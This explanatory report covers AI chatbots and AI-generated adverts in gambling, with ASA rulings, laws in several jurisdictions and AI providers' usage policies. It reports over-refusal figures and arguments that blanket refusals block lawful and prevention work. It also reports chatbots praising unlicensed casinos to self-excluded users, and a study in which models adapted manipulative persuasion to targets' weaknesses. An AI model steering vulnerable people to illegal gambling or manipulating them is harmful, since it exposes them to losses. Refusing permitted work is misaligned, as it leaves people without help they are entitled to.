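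OpenAI could make the better argument that the names of unlicensed casinos are facts, that an adult can find them with an ordinary search, and that journalists and regulators have good reasons to ask for them. This is a reasonable defence of explaining what these sites are and why they are illegal. It is a weaker defence of a ranked list with bonuses, which directs a relapsing gambler to casinos just as an affiliate's page does, even if every line is true. Margaret needed to know that an unlicensed casino might not pay her, and a list of bonuses leaves that out.

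The Dutch test also found factual errors. Three of the ten assistants gave misleading information about whether an operator had a Dutch licence, a simple fact that is publicly available.

Microsoft replied that Copilot encourages users to review its sources and has several layers of protection, including automated safety systems and human review. Checking sources is good advice when they are independent, but if Copilot's source is an affiliate's page, a user who checks it lands on an advert with a sign-up link. Copilot sometimes added useful context, and in France it warned of fraud and said it did not "encourage" the use of the casinos it listed. But people who have self-excluded already know that gambling is dangerous for them, so a general warning probably does little to stop them.

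### What companies and regulators have done since

No company that replied in March promised a specific change. Google told the Guardian that Gemini is designed to give helpful information and highlight risks where appropriate. Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and X did not respond to Investigate Europe.

When OpenAI introduced adverts to ChatGPT in the Netherlands in August 2026, it did not allow gambling companies to buy them (Noeken, 2026, *Voorlopig geen gokreclames in ChatGPT*). Licensed Dutch bookmakers therefore can't advertise in ChatGPT, but it gave KVA's researchers the names of unlicensed ones.

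Regulators have mostly pursued gambling operators and their promoters. On 9 March 2026, the day Investigate Europe published its findings, the Dutch regulator Kansspelautoriteit (2026) issued a sanction decision over adverts for unlicensed gambling. The European Commission said it was monitoring how chatbots interact with users and would assess whether to follow up.

The British Gambling Commission had asked Google to remove five of the eight casinos in the MyStake investigation from its results, but in April 2026 a simple search still led to all of them. The Commission was then due to get powers to ask a court to block illegal websites, and the government had given it an extra £26 million over three years to tackle them. In November it announced that it would also target illegal operators' money, assets and business models (Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Widens Illegal Market Fight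 to Payments*). That could work better than blocking, because an operator can replace a blocked website more easily than it can find a new way to take payments.

That month, the Commission also published its first survey baseline for the use of illegal sites and figures on how many visits come from search engines (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Illegal Gambling Index Sets First Baseline*). Until then it had no consistent starting point for judging whether its work was reducing illegal gambling. Neither chatbot investigation measured how many people followed a recommendation and placed a bet.

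Cleaning up search results could also improve chatbots' answers when they rely on live search, but it wouldn't change what a model learned in training. It is hard to tell how far that work has got. In its reply to a freedom of information request, *Google's UK search results into compliance with UK gambling regulation*, the Gambling Commission confirmed that it holds further records of its dealings with Google but refused to release them because they would reveal its enforcement methods.

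## Do advertising laws cover adverts made with AI?

In Britain they do, because the rules concern what an advert shows and who sees it, not how the advertiser made it. The advertising industry writes these rules in the CAP Code, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) judges complaints. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports that the ASA holds AI-made adverts to the same standards as others and has already ruled against an AI photo editor's advert over an AI-generated picture of a woman in a suggestive pose. The ASA can tell an advertiser to withdraw an advert but can't issue fines. The Gambling Commission can fine licensed operators, whose licences require them to follow the advertising codes.

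Since October 2022, the Code has barred gambling adverts from featuring any person or character who appeals strongly to under-18s. It also bars anyone who is, or seems to be, under 25 from gambling in these adverts or playing a significant part in them. The betting company Midnite has broken both rules with AI-generated people.

### A copy of a real footballer

On 25 May 2025 Midnite posted an AI-made video on X in which Trent Alexander-Arnold, who was about to leave Liverpool for Real Madrid, gives a farewell speech to his team-mates. A caption labelled it an AI-generated parody, and a reply underneath added an 18+ notice and a safer-gambling message. Two people complained, one of them a researcher at the University of Bristol, and the ASA upheld their complaint.

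Midnite admitted that Alexander-Arnold was a high-risk choice because of his appeal to children. It argued that the post was editorial content, which the Code doesn't cover. The post had no odds, offer or link, and Midnite called it topical football humour that wasn't meant to sell anything.

The ASA replied that the Code also covers posts in unpaid space that a company controls, if they are directly connected with what it supplies. Midnite takes bets on football, and it posted the video, which showed its logo throughout, while the player's transfer was in the news. The ASA decided that Midnite's purpose was to promote its brand through a viral video.

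Midnite said the logo appeared by default and that it had added the safer-gambling message voluntarily. It warned that if the ASA treated such messages as a sign of advertising, operators would stop using them. This is a fair point because the ASA did count the message as part of the post's reference to gambling, and an operator that leaves it out now has a slightly better case that its joke isn't an advert. But the logo and the timing would probably have been enough without the message.

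Wiggin's *Your ‘editorial’ content may well be an ‘advert’* concludes that the ASA has wide scope to treat humorous posts and memes as adverts when a brand is clearly behind them. On that reasoning, Kalshi's Instagram post about Rory McIlroy, which mentioned no bet or odds, would probably have counted as an advert if a British bookmaker had published it.

The ASA held that viewers would clearly recognise Alexander-Arnold, so the AI depiction had the same strong appeal as the player. The parody label didn't remove that appeal, because a 12-year-old who admires a footballer can enjoy a labelled imitation of him. Midnite had used the same editorial defence for a video of the footballer Son Heung-Min lifting a trophy, and the ASA upheld that complaint too.

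The rule doesn't cover every famous player. Browne Jacobson's *Star players, big stakes* reports that in May 2026 the ASA rejected a complaint about a Betway post featuring Thierry Henry, who has retired. An AI copy of Henry would presumably be allowed on the same grounds if Betway had his permission.

### A presenter who doesn't exist

The other case was a paid TikTok advert that ran during the 2026 World Cup. In it, a man using a gambling app on his phone tells viewers to bet £10 on the big match and get £30 in free bets with Midnite. An affiliate, Limay Media, generated the man with AI without basing him on a real person. *ASA Bans a Midnite TikTok Ad Built Around an AI Character* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Limay argued the man had no age because he wasn't real.

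The rule still applies to an invented man with no date of birth, because the Code covers anyone who "was, or seemed to be, under 25", as Evans reports. The ASA put the man in this advert in his late teens or early twenties, citing his smooth skin, boyish hairstyle and excited manner. A synthetic presenter has to look at least 25 but, unlike a human actor, does not have to be that age.

Limay also said it had meant to depict an adult, but that is the wrong standard because people aged 18 to 24 are adults too. Mullan (2026) reports in *ASA Upholds Complaint Over Midnite Affiliate's TikTok Ad* that the ASA had "seen no evidence" that the prompt asked for someone aged 25 or over. Advertisers therefore have a reason to keep their prompts, although a careful prompt wouldn't make an advert acceptable if the character still looked 19.

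Midnite said it had neither approved the advert nor hired Limay to run paid social media posts. Limay said one person had mistakenly skipped the usual sign-off, and that a manager removed the advert within a few hours. The ASA told both companies not to feature anyone who looks under 25, including AI-generated characters, in their gambling adverts, and Midnite ended its contract with Limay. Skipping sign-off is a more serious weakness now that an affiliate can make fifty versions of an advert in a day, because someone has to check how old the people in each version look.

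### Why a stated age is not enough

The Alexander-Arnold video would have been acceptable in a place that under-18s couldn't enter. X doesn't recommend gambling companies' posts to users registered as under 18, or let them follow those companies' accounts. The ASA still did not accept these controls as adequate protection, because X relied on users to state their own age when they signed up.

The ruling draws on several studies by Ofcom, the communications regulator:

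- In a 2022 study of 1,000 social media users aged 8 to 17, 32% had at least one account with a registered age of 18 or over, and 20% used X.
- In a 2024 survey, parents reported that 10% of children aged 12 to 15 used X. The figure was 17% at ages 16 and 17, and 19% among boys of that age.
- In May 2023, X reached 1.4 million people aged 15 to 17, which was 60% of those online.

The 17% and the 60% can both be right, because reach usually counts anyone who opened the site or app during the month, while parents report what they know about. If children on X were as likely as other children to have an adult account, about 6% of children on social media (32% of 20%) could be on X with an adult account. This estimate is crude because a child's adult account may be on another platform. The ASA didn't need a precise number, because it only had to find that a significant number of children could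 probably see the post.

It left open whether X complied with the Online Safety Act, whose child protection duties were due to take effect two months after the post. The Act's strictest age checks apply to pornography and content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, so they weren't designed to keep children from seeing a bookmaker's humorous posts.

Labelling an advert doesn't stop children from seeing it either. In the ASA's *Dribble Media Ltd* ruling, a parent complained after their 13-year-old son saw a paid post for Midnite, labelled as an advert, in his TikTok feed. The post showed an influencer spending a cosy Friday night having a bath and playing a bingo-style game on her television.

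In other circumstances the ASA does accept registered ages. Osborne Clarke (2025) describes how it rejected a complaint about a Match Bingo advert that ran at the start and end of a cartoon about Tottenham Hotspur. Only 6.5% of the video's viewers were registered as under 18, well below the ASA's limit of 25%. Osborne Clarke points out that the ASA applies this limit although the gambling section of the Code doesn't mention it. Even if 32% of the under-18 viewers had registered as adults, the true share would be only 9.6%. The ASA also counted it in Match Bingo's favour that it had checked the channel's audience in advance, and thought the cartoon's satire about managers and pundits had less appeal to children.

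The two decisions are consistent if strong appeal to under-18s decides which test applies. An advert with a current Premier League star must then have practically no children in its audience, while one without strong appeal needs only an audience that is at least three-quarters adult. That audience can still include many children. If under-18s account for 6.5% of a video's million views, they have watched it 65,000 times.

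The Code also protects vulnerable adults through a general duty to advertise responsibly. *ASA Rules Against Affiliate Ad On Self-Exclusion Search* (2026) reports that a betting affiliate broke this rule when its paid advert appeared above the results for "self exclusion bookies". Advertisers have to consider who is likely to search for a phrase, even when it brings in customers cheaply.

### Consent in Australia

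The Australian bookmaker Sportsbet, the official gambling partner of the Australian Football League (AFL), ran into trouble over AI-made footballers for a different reason. It posted Instagram clips in which AI versions of players and coaches delivered lines from films, television shows and speeches. In one, Lachie Neale marks his move to Collingwood by repeating a speech in which the rapper Snoop Dogg thanks himself.

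The AFL players' union objected that nobody had asked the players before Sportsbet used them in AI-generated videos. Bot Mutiny's *AFL Tells Sportsbet to Stop Using Players in AI-Generated Videos Without Permission* (2026) reports that the 2023–2027 collective agreement between the league and the players lets Sportsbet use their images without permission in some circumstances, but doesn't mention AI. Alex Taverner, the union's head of legal affairs, said AI images of players always need the players' approval, and the AFL told Sportsbet to stop. The clips were restricted to adults, and Sportsbet took them down after Guardian Australia contacted it.

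Requiring consent protects a player's control over how his face is used, but it has little to do with protecting children. If Neale had agreed to the video for a fee, the union would have had no complaint, but a teenage fan could have found it just as funny. In Britain, the ASA would presumably have upheld the complaint about Alexander-Arnold even if he had signed a contract.

*AFL Orders Sportsbet To Stop Using AI-Generated Player Content* (Mullan, 2026) reports that a federal ban on athletes in gambling adverts takes effect in 2027. The ban will cover AI clips only if a synthetic copy of an athlete counts as the athlete. If it doesn't, bookmakers could replace the athletes they used to pay with AI copies, and the athletes would have only their image rights to protect them.

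### European Union

EU countries set their own rules on gambling adverts, but some EU-wide laws limit how platforms and AI systems may promote any product or service. The Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, bans adverts based on profiling when the platform knows with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor. It defines an advert as information that a platform is paid specifically to promote. This definition does not cover the influencer posts in the TikTok audit, because the brands paid the influencers and not TikTok.

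Under the narrow definition, the ban also doesn't cover posts from an AI-generated presenter with its own account, because the operator or affiliate that created it pays neither the platform nor an influencer.

The same Act bans platforms from using sensitive personal data, including health data, to target adverts at people of any age. A diagnosis of gambling disorder is health data, but advertising software can find heavy gamblers without one, so the ban probably does little to protect them.

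The EU's AI Act is more directly relevant. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban covers more than generative AI, so it could apply to the kind of model Sky Betting used to rank its customers.

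A regulator would still have to prove each part of that definition. A 15-year-old is vulnerable by age, but the case is harder to make for an adult who chases losses, because the Act doesn't list addiction and a regulator would have to treat gambling disorder as a disability. Debt might count as an economic situation, although the Act's example is extreme poverty. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban give the example of an algorithm that targets adverts for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are in serious financial trouble. An algorithm that sends casino bonuses to the same people would be hard to distinguish from it.

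The AI Act also sets labelling duties that start on 2 August 2026. The company that provides an AI generator must mark its output in a way that software can detect, though EU lawmakers moved to give generators already on the market some extra months. Whoever uses AI to make a deepfake must tell viewers that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The fake Ronaldo needs a visible label, but an invented man who recommends a casino may not, because he resembles no existing person.

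The European Commission could narrow these gaps through the proposed Digital Fairness Act, the consumer law that would also ban loot box sales to minors. Its 2025 consultation on the Act covered hidden advertising by influencers and personalisation that exploits consumers' weaknesses. Influencers who conceal a payment already break EU consumer law, so a new disclosure duty would add much less than a limit on how platforms recommend commercial posts to minors.

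### United States

Existing American law gives celebrities a reasonable case against advertisers who copy their likeness with AI. In New York, for example, an advertiser needs a person's written consent to use their name or likeness. In November 2026 LeBron James sued the developers of an AI-powered betting app, alleging that they had used AI-generated images of him in their marketing without permission (gen-ai.news, *LeBron James Sues Sports-Betting App for Using AI-Generated Images of Him*, 2026). James has advertised Polymarket, so he also has a commercial reason to stop others from using his face without paying him.

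Since June 2026, a New York law has also required businesses that advertise their own goods or services to disclose conspicuously any "synthetic performer" they know is in an advert. A synthetic performer is defined as an AI-made figure that gives the impression of a human performance but isn't recognisable as any identifiable performer. The law doesn't apply to audio adverts, or to adverts that use AI only to translate what a human performer says.

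New York and the EU therefore require visible labels on opposite kinds of synthetic people.

| | AI copy of a real person | Invented AI presenter |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, CAP Code | Barred from gambling adverts if the person appeals strongly to under-18s | Barred if they look under 25 or appeal strongly to under-18s |
| EU, AI Act | Visible label and hidden marking | Hidden marking, probably no visible label |
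| New York | Written consent | Visible label |

If Kalshi ran its 2025 NBA Finals advert in New York today, it would probably need a label. The penalty for omitting one is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, and an advertiser could easily make more than the penalty by breaking the law. In the New York University research described earlier, clicks fell by 31.5% when viewers learned that AI had made an advert. At that rate, an advert that gets 1,000 clicks without a label would lose about 315 of them with one. Those clicks would be worth about $2,400 at the $7.53 a click that Ju and Aral paid.

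Federal law also covers some invented presenters. A Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans fake testimonials, including those from AI-generated people. An advert in which an AI-generated young man claims to have paid off his student loan at an online casino would break the rule, but one in which he only urges viewers to bet might not.

Neither state gambling regulators nor the federal futures regulator fully covers prediction-market adverts. State gambling regulators set advertising rules for licensed sportsbooks. Massachusetts, for example, allows them to advertise only where at least 75% of the expected audience is 21 or over. The prediction market Kalshi is federally registered as a futures exchange and regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC's powers over advertising mainly concern fraud and misleading claims. They are better suited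 to adverts for commodity futures than to sports memes, which can be truthful about the odds and still appeal strongly to a 16-year-old.

The courts may decide which rules apply. If the Supreme Court takes New Jersey's case and lets states regulate sports contracts, state limits on sportsbook adverts could also apply to Kalshi and Polymarket. The American bills on AI-tailored betting offers wouldn't settle this, since they mostly concern how operators use customer data, not what their adverts look like.

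### The proposal to ban nearly all gambling adverts

The House of Lords Liaison Committee reviewed the evidence on gambling adverts and thinks that rules about faces and ages are not enough. Its report *Gambling Harm—Time for Action* (September 2026) called for a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising as soon as practicable. The ban would exempt adverts for on-course betting at horse and greyhound races, and the government would assess the risk of lottery adverts before deciding whether to include them.

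The committee also made narrower recommendations in case its proposed near-total ban is refused. These cover areas such as free bets, influencers and content marketing, meaning posts like the Alexander-Arnold parody. Evans (2026), in *House of Lords committee urges near-total ban on gambling advertising*, reports that the committee wants the Gambling Commission to replace the ASA as the main regulator of gambling adverts. The committee objects that the present system relies partly on the industry to regulate itself.

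Opponents of a ban mainly argue that it would push customers to unlicensed operators, which would keep advertising. Focus Gaming News' *UK lawmakers unite to renew push for gambling advertising reforms* reports an estimate, from research for the Betting and Gaming Council, that illegal operators account for almost half of British gambling advertising. The council warns that illegal operators could outspend licensed ones within two years.

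A rise in the illegal share of advertising spending doesn't show that customers are moving. Suppose licensed operators spend £100 million on adverts and illegal ones £90 million, so the illegal share is 47%. If the licensed companies cut their budgets to £60 million to absorb higher taxes, the illegal share rises to 60% even though illegal operators spend no more. Some licensed operators are cutting back on marketing because of a tax rise. To test the industry's claim, researchers would need to follow customers and see where they bet after the adverts stop.

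UK Parliament's *Comprehensive ban on gambling advertising recommended by new Lords report* (2026) records that the committee was unconvinced that customers would move to illegal operators. It thought a ban would shrink the whole sector, and that worries about illegal operators shouldn't stop the government from dealing with harm from licensed ones. Its prediction is reasonable given the evidence about demand, but it could be wrong, and even a modest move to unlicensed casinos would seriously harm people on GamStop.

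In November 2026, the government rejected the Lords' call for a ban on gambling adverts. Bjoerck (2026), in *UK rejects Lords' call for gambling ad ban*, reports its reasons. The government thinks that a ban would be poorly aimed at vulnerable gamblers, and that customers might struggle to work out which operators hold a licence. Without adverts from licensed brands, a person who has decided to gamble may not recognise a safe site. But if every gambling advert were illegal, viewers and platforms could treat any casino advert as suspect without looking up a licence. That would help against AI-made fakes, which can imitate a licensed brand as easily as a celebrity.

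The government has accepted that it needs to close a legal gap. Ministers can regulate gambling adverts under section 328 of the Gambling Act 2005, but section 333(6) restricts that power online, where most AI-made adverts appear. The government says it will act once it finds a suitable bill, but has given no date. It is also consulting on a ban on adverts and sponsorship deals that involve unlicensed operators, according to the House of Lords Library.

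### Who answers for the company behind the generator?

The ASA holds advertisers responsible for adverts that software writes or picks. Mondaq's *After the ASA upholds complaints against Nike, Lacoste and Superdry* describes how one of Google's automated formats produced the headline "Weight Loss Injections" for Phlo Technologies. This amounted to advertising a prescription-only medicine to the public, and the ASA didn't accept automation as an excuse. Holding advertisers responsible is sensible because they profit from the campaign and can check it before it runs.

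Advertising law helps much less when nobody can find the advertiser. The people behind the fake Ronaldo and MrBeast adverts won't respond to the ASA. The platform that carried the video and the provider of the AI model that made it can be found, but almost none of the rules above make the model's provider responsible for what an advert shows. The EU requires the provider to mark the file as AI-generated. New York's disclosure law applies to businesses that advertise what they sell. A 2024 Tennessee law goes further and covers suppliers of tools for copying a person's voice or likeness without permission, but only if that is the tool's primary purpose, so it probably doesn't cover a general video generator such as Veo 3.

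British gambling law might apply to an AI provider that knowingly helped to advertise unlawful gambling. Under section 327 of the Gambling Act, a person also advertises gambling if they help with an activity that they know or believe is designed to encourage it, and advertising unlawful gambling is an offence. This could cover an animator who knowingly made a video for an unlicensed casino. A company whose software makes millions of videos a day doesn't know about each one, but a prosecutor would have a better case if the company's own monitoring had flagged the casino's account and it did nothing. The drawback, as with Sky Betting, is that a company liable only for what it knows has a reason not to check how its software is used.

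It is even harder to say which rules apply to a chatbot's list of casinos outside GamStop. Nobody pays for the list, so it isn't an advert under the Digital Services Act, and the CAP Code covers companies that promote their own goods and services. But section 327 also covers anyone who does anything to encourage people to use gambling facilities, and it doesn't mention payment. It is unclear whether a company "encourages" people to gamble when its chatbot praises a casino's bonuses.

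## Should AI models refuse, limit or flag such campaigns?

Advertising law places few obligations on AI providers, so they largely set their own rules on which campaigns their models will help with. A model or its provider can refuse a request, limit it (for example, by accepting it only from approved advertisers), or do the work and flag it for someone to review.

### What the providers' rules cover

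Of five large AI providers, only OpenAI names gambling in its general usage rules. The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, with Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes the chatbot Grok.

| Provider | Gambling | A real person's likeness | Minors and vulnerable people |
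|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bars "real money gambling" | Bars use without consent if it could confuse people about what is authentic | Bars promoting age-restricted goods and services to minors, and exploiting people's vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic | No ban on any industry as such | Bars misleading impersonation but allows clearly disclosed parody | Bars deceptive or abusive practices that exploit people, including by age, disability or economic situation |
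| Google | No specific rule, but bars help with illegal activity | Bars impersonation meant to deceive, unless the user explicitly discloses it | No specific rule on marketing |
| Meta | No specific rule, but bars help with illegal activity | Bars impersonation without consent or a legal right | Requires age checks on some material where the law does |
| SpaceXSI | No specific rule, but regulated businesses must follow their regulations | Bars deceptive impersonation and false endorsements | No specific rule on marketing |

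OpenAI doesn't define "real money gambling". The ban might only stop customers from using its software to place bets or run a casino, or it might also stop a licensed bookmaker from asking ChatGPT for a headline. It's also unclear whether the ban covers prediction markets such as Kalshi. P.J. Accetturo asked ChatGPT for ideas when he made Kalshi's advert in 2025, but a director who wanted to do the same today couldn't tell from the policy whether it was allowed.

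Anthropic's policy would allow the headline. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, the version in force since 12 November 2026 makes clear that the policy doesn't exclude whole industries. Its ban on exploiting people resembles the one in the EU's AI Act, but its list of vulnerabilities is open-ended, so it could cover gambling disorder whether or not the disorder counts as a disability. The policy also bans networks of sites that pose as independent sources to influence search engines or AI systems. Affiliates who use the names of gambling-harm researchers on their casino pages could easily break that rule.

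Google, Meta and SpaceXSI rely mainly on the law, but the same casino advert can be legal in one country and illegal in another. A user can also request a thirty-second video without naming a country.

All of these policies govern what users do with a model, which is different from how the model behaves. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that many developers train their models to be polite without forbidding users to write impolite text. With gambling, a model can be laxer than its developer's policy. SpaceXSI tells customers in regulated industries to follow the regulations, yet in the March 2026 chatbot test Peigné and Portocarrero found that Grok praised the "very generous bonuses" of Curaçao casinos to users in Spain.

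Providers also act after a request has gone through. The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes automated systems and human reviewers that look for signs of misuse. Anthropic may warn a customer, slow or limit their access, or close the account.

### Rules on faces and on adverts inside chatbots

Companies whose tools generate synthetic people add their own rules. Synthesia, which sells AI presenters, bars customers from using its stock presenters to create or sell NFTs (crypto collectibles), according to ConductAtlas. OpenAI forbids users of its advert-making tools to copy a person's voice or likeness, or invent an endorsement, without authority. It also does not guarantee that the adverts comply with the law, which leaves the advertiser responsible, as the ASA does.

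Google screens requests to its video generator Veo for content such as violence, sexual material and personal information. A request for a video of a cheerful man offering a free bet contains none of these. People copied with the Gemini app can complain to Google, but only if they are at least 18 and pass a selfie check. A 17-year-old footballer therefore can't complain this way, and an adult player has to know which company's tool made the fake.

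OpenAI is much more precise about adverts that appear inside ChatGPT. Its *Ad policies* (2026) ban adverts for wagering money on "games of chance, skill, or uncertain outcomes", including lotteries. "Uncertain outcomes" seems to cover prediction markets, however American courts classify them. A casino may advertise its hotel rooms if gambling isn't the focus. OpenAI also keeps all adverts out of conversations that discuss gambling or reveal serious financial hardship, so a person who describes their losses shouldn't see an advert for a loan. It bars online casinos and sportsbooks from its shopping features too.

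OpenAI requires financial advertisers to get approval in advance. Its list of categories that it may approve in the United States includes brokerages but doesn't mention crypto. A large crypto exchange might qualify as an investing service, but a new token would have little chance of approval, because OpenAI excludes alternative investments and promises of guaranteed returns.

Games with loot boxes could probably advertise with OpenAI, which may allow digital games that don't involve real-money wagering or cash prizes. Teenagers shouldn't see these adverts, because OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* exclude teenagers from advertising on every tier. But OpenAI uses age prediction to decide who gets the teenage version, so a 15-year-old misclassified as an adult could still see them.

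Keeping adverts separate from answers also matters. Meguellati and colleagues cite user research by Tang and co-authors, who found that people often miss personalised adverts in a chatbot's replies unless someone points them out, and that disclosing the adverts made people trust the chatbot less.

### How often do models refuse?

The closest test to gambling adverts concerned vaping, smoking and other health risks. In May 2025, Chu, Modi and colleagues sent each of ten image generators 100 requests for pictures that, for example, made 15-year-old smokers look cool or showed a young person as fit and vibrant because of vaping (*Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards*, 2026). They judged 52% of the 1,000 results harmful. The rate was 0% for ChatGPT, 9% for Adobe Firefly, 64% for Gemini, 65% for Midjourney and 98% for Reve.

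Chu and colleagues also tested two video generators in June 2025, with 50 requests each. OpenAI's Sora produced harmful videos for 52% of them. Google's Flow, which ran on Veo 3, the model used to make the Kalshi advert, did so for 30%. Sora made a harmful video for all ten requests about teenage smokers, although ChatGPT had refused every request for such pictures. Both tools are from OpenAI, so a provider's written rules are a poor guide to what each of its products will refuse.

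To check that the image tools weren't refusing everything, Chu and colleagues also sent them harmless requests, and eight of the ten tools fulfilled all of these. But these requests were very plain, such as "Create an image of a person", so they don't show whether a tool would refuse an anti-vaping poster. In 206 of the 364 cases where a tool produced no image, it gave no reason, so a health campaigner would not have known what to change.

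*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models in conversation on 472 unethical persuasion tasks, including financial scams, with another model playing the target. It counted a refusal only if the persuading model named the ethical problem, clearly declined and kept declining. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the tasks, while Mistral-7B, a small open model, accepted most of them.

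When Claude 3.5 Sonnet did take part, it often used manipulative tactics, which Liu and colleagues see as a gap in its safety training. Their comparison between models is not quite fair, because they scored each model only on the tasks it accepted, so Claude's score comes from a smaller and different set of tasks.

They also found, more importantly for gambling, that models which knew a target's weaknesses adapted their tactics to them, even when the goal was ethically neutral. The models also behaved worse under pressure to succeed. A bookmaker's brief to "win back" a customer, with a betting history attached, contains both the weakness and the pressure. AI providers could therefore forbid companies to put records of customers' losses into marketing prompts. The targets were simulated, though, so the study shows which tactics the models tried but not whether they would work on people.

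Newer models usually refuse clearly harmful requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, which refused 59.7% to 98.4% of the prompts in sets of harmful requests. A refusal can come from a filter that blocks the request, from the model itself, or from a filter on the finished output. In one set of harmful prompts, the provider's filter stopped 18.6% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model turned down another 71.1%. Counting only the model's own refusals would have missed about a fifth of all refusals in that set.

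General safety training doesn't guarantee that a system will recognise gambling promotion as a problem. *HarmProfile* (2026) records one case in which a model, MiniMax-M2.7, gave practical help to someone who wanted to earn commission by promoting offshore gambling sites, though a single case doesn't show how often this happens. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a safety filter, already in commercial use, that let undisguised requests of this kind through because its training had not included the category.

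### The case for refusing

The harm from some campaigns is easy to foresee. In the Australian trial, people who opted out of betting messages spent 39% less than those who kept getting them, so a provider whose model writes such messages can expect some recipients to lose more. But this prediction applies to a group, and a provider can't tell which advert will hurt someone, just as with adverts for beer. Foreseeable harm is a strong reason to refuse a message for people in trouble, but a weaker reason to refuse a poster for a well-known bookmaker.

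The scale of AI-generated advertising strengthens the case for AI providers to intervene. Meguellati and colleagues put the marginal cost of an AI-written advert near zero. One rule at a provider could stop thousands of adverts that a regulator would have to handle complaint by complaint, but a mistake in that rule would also affect thousands of adverts.

Many of the people affected by these campaigns did not choose to be involved. A child did not choose to see a casino advert on TikTok, and a footballer did not choose to appear in one. Lack of choice can't justify an AI model's refusal on its own, because people don't choose to see most adverts. It counts for much more when the viewer is less able than most adults to resist the offer, or has already said no, as people on GamStop have by asking licensed operators to keep away.

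### The case against refusing

Most adults may gamble legally, and licensed companies may advertise to them. A private AI company can still decline lawful work, as a newspaper can decline an advert, but a few providers supply much of the market. The British government rejected a ban on gambling adverts in November 2026. If every large AI provider refused to make them, the providers would be overriding part of that decision without a vote. The effect would be much milder than a ban, since bookmakers could still hire people to make adverts.

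Laws differ between countries, so a single rule is awkward. If a provider applied the strictest law everywhere, game companies advertising in Japan would have to follow Belgian law. A provider could instead ask where the advert will run, though the customer can lie. OpenAI already approves some financial advertisers in one country only, so country-specific rules are workable when a provider knows who its customer is.

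Refusal also matters less if another tool will produce the same material, and the image test found several that would. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to control. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for private use on people's own machines. Meta can't see what those copies write. For the models it runs itself, Meta keeps customers' content to detect rule-breaking, according to ConductAtlas.

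Suppose a provider gets 1,000 requests for gambling adverts, 100 of them from different unlicensed operators, and 40 of those 100 make the problem obvious. If the provider refuses those 40 and 80% of the refused operators find another tool, refusal would stop about eight of the 100 unlicensed operators from getting an advert made with AI.

| Rule | Lawful requests refused | Unlicensed adverts prevented |
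|---|---|---|
| Refuse all gambling adverts | 900 | 20 |
| Refuse only the obviously unlawful ones | 0 | 8 |

If only half found another tool, the broad rule would prevent 50 adverts and the other rule 20. Whatever the share who find another tool, the broad rule prevents two and a half times as many adverts and turns away 900 lawful customers. Which rule is better depends on how much harm lawful adverts do, and the evidence on that is incomplete.

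Refusal probably works better on consumers than on businesses. An affiliate who earns commission has good reason to spend an afternoon installing another model. A person on GamStop who asks a chatbot for a casino late at night may not go to that trouble. Even a short delay can help someone who wants to stop, though they could still find a casino through a search engine in seconds.

Advertising platforms can catch some of what AI providers miss, because they see adverts regardless of which tool made them. *Interactor* (2026) describes a live system that writes search adverts and checks them with more than 100 rules as well as trained models. It applies the same checks to adverts that advertisers upload themselves. Unpaid posts don't go through this kind of review.

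Some evidence supports the objection that blunt refusals block good work. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that current models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in one set, but 15.2% to 45.2% of harmless prompts in a harder set. Prevention campaigns are likely to resemble the harder set, because they have to depict what they warn about. *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements* describes one such use of image and text generators, in a field where health agencies usually respond slowly. An advert about gambling harm might similarly need a slot machine and a convincing casino slogan.

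A model that refused to discuss casino adverts also couldn't help researchers study them. *Multimodal Generative AI and Foundation Models for Behavioural Health in Online Gambling* (2025) proposes using generative AI to find risky features in gambling adverts, such as bold graphics that overshadow a warning.

A good rule can avoid much of the problem of blocking legitimate texts. The filter in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* now screens for texts that advance gambling rather than texts that merely mention it, so it allows analysis for regulators and warnings to the public.

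### Five briefs

The right response depends on the information a request provides. These five briefs are hypothetical, but most resemble real campaigns.

| Brief | What the model can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| A licensed bookmaker's advert for adults | The brand, the offer and any false promises | Whether the licence is real and valid where the advert runs, and who will see it |
| The same advert with a presenter who looks 19 | The presenter's apparent age | The country, and whether the platform keeps children out |
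| Copy for people who have self-excluded | The audience, if the brief names it | Who is actually on the mailing list |
| A loot-box advert in a children's cartoon style | The style, the boxes and any missing disclosure | The game's age rating, the country and the players' ages |
| A video of a footballer who hasn't consented | His name or photograph in the prompt | Whether he has signed a contract |

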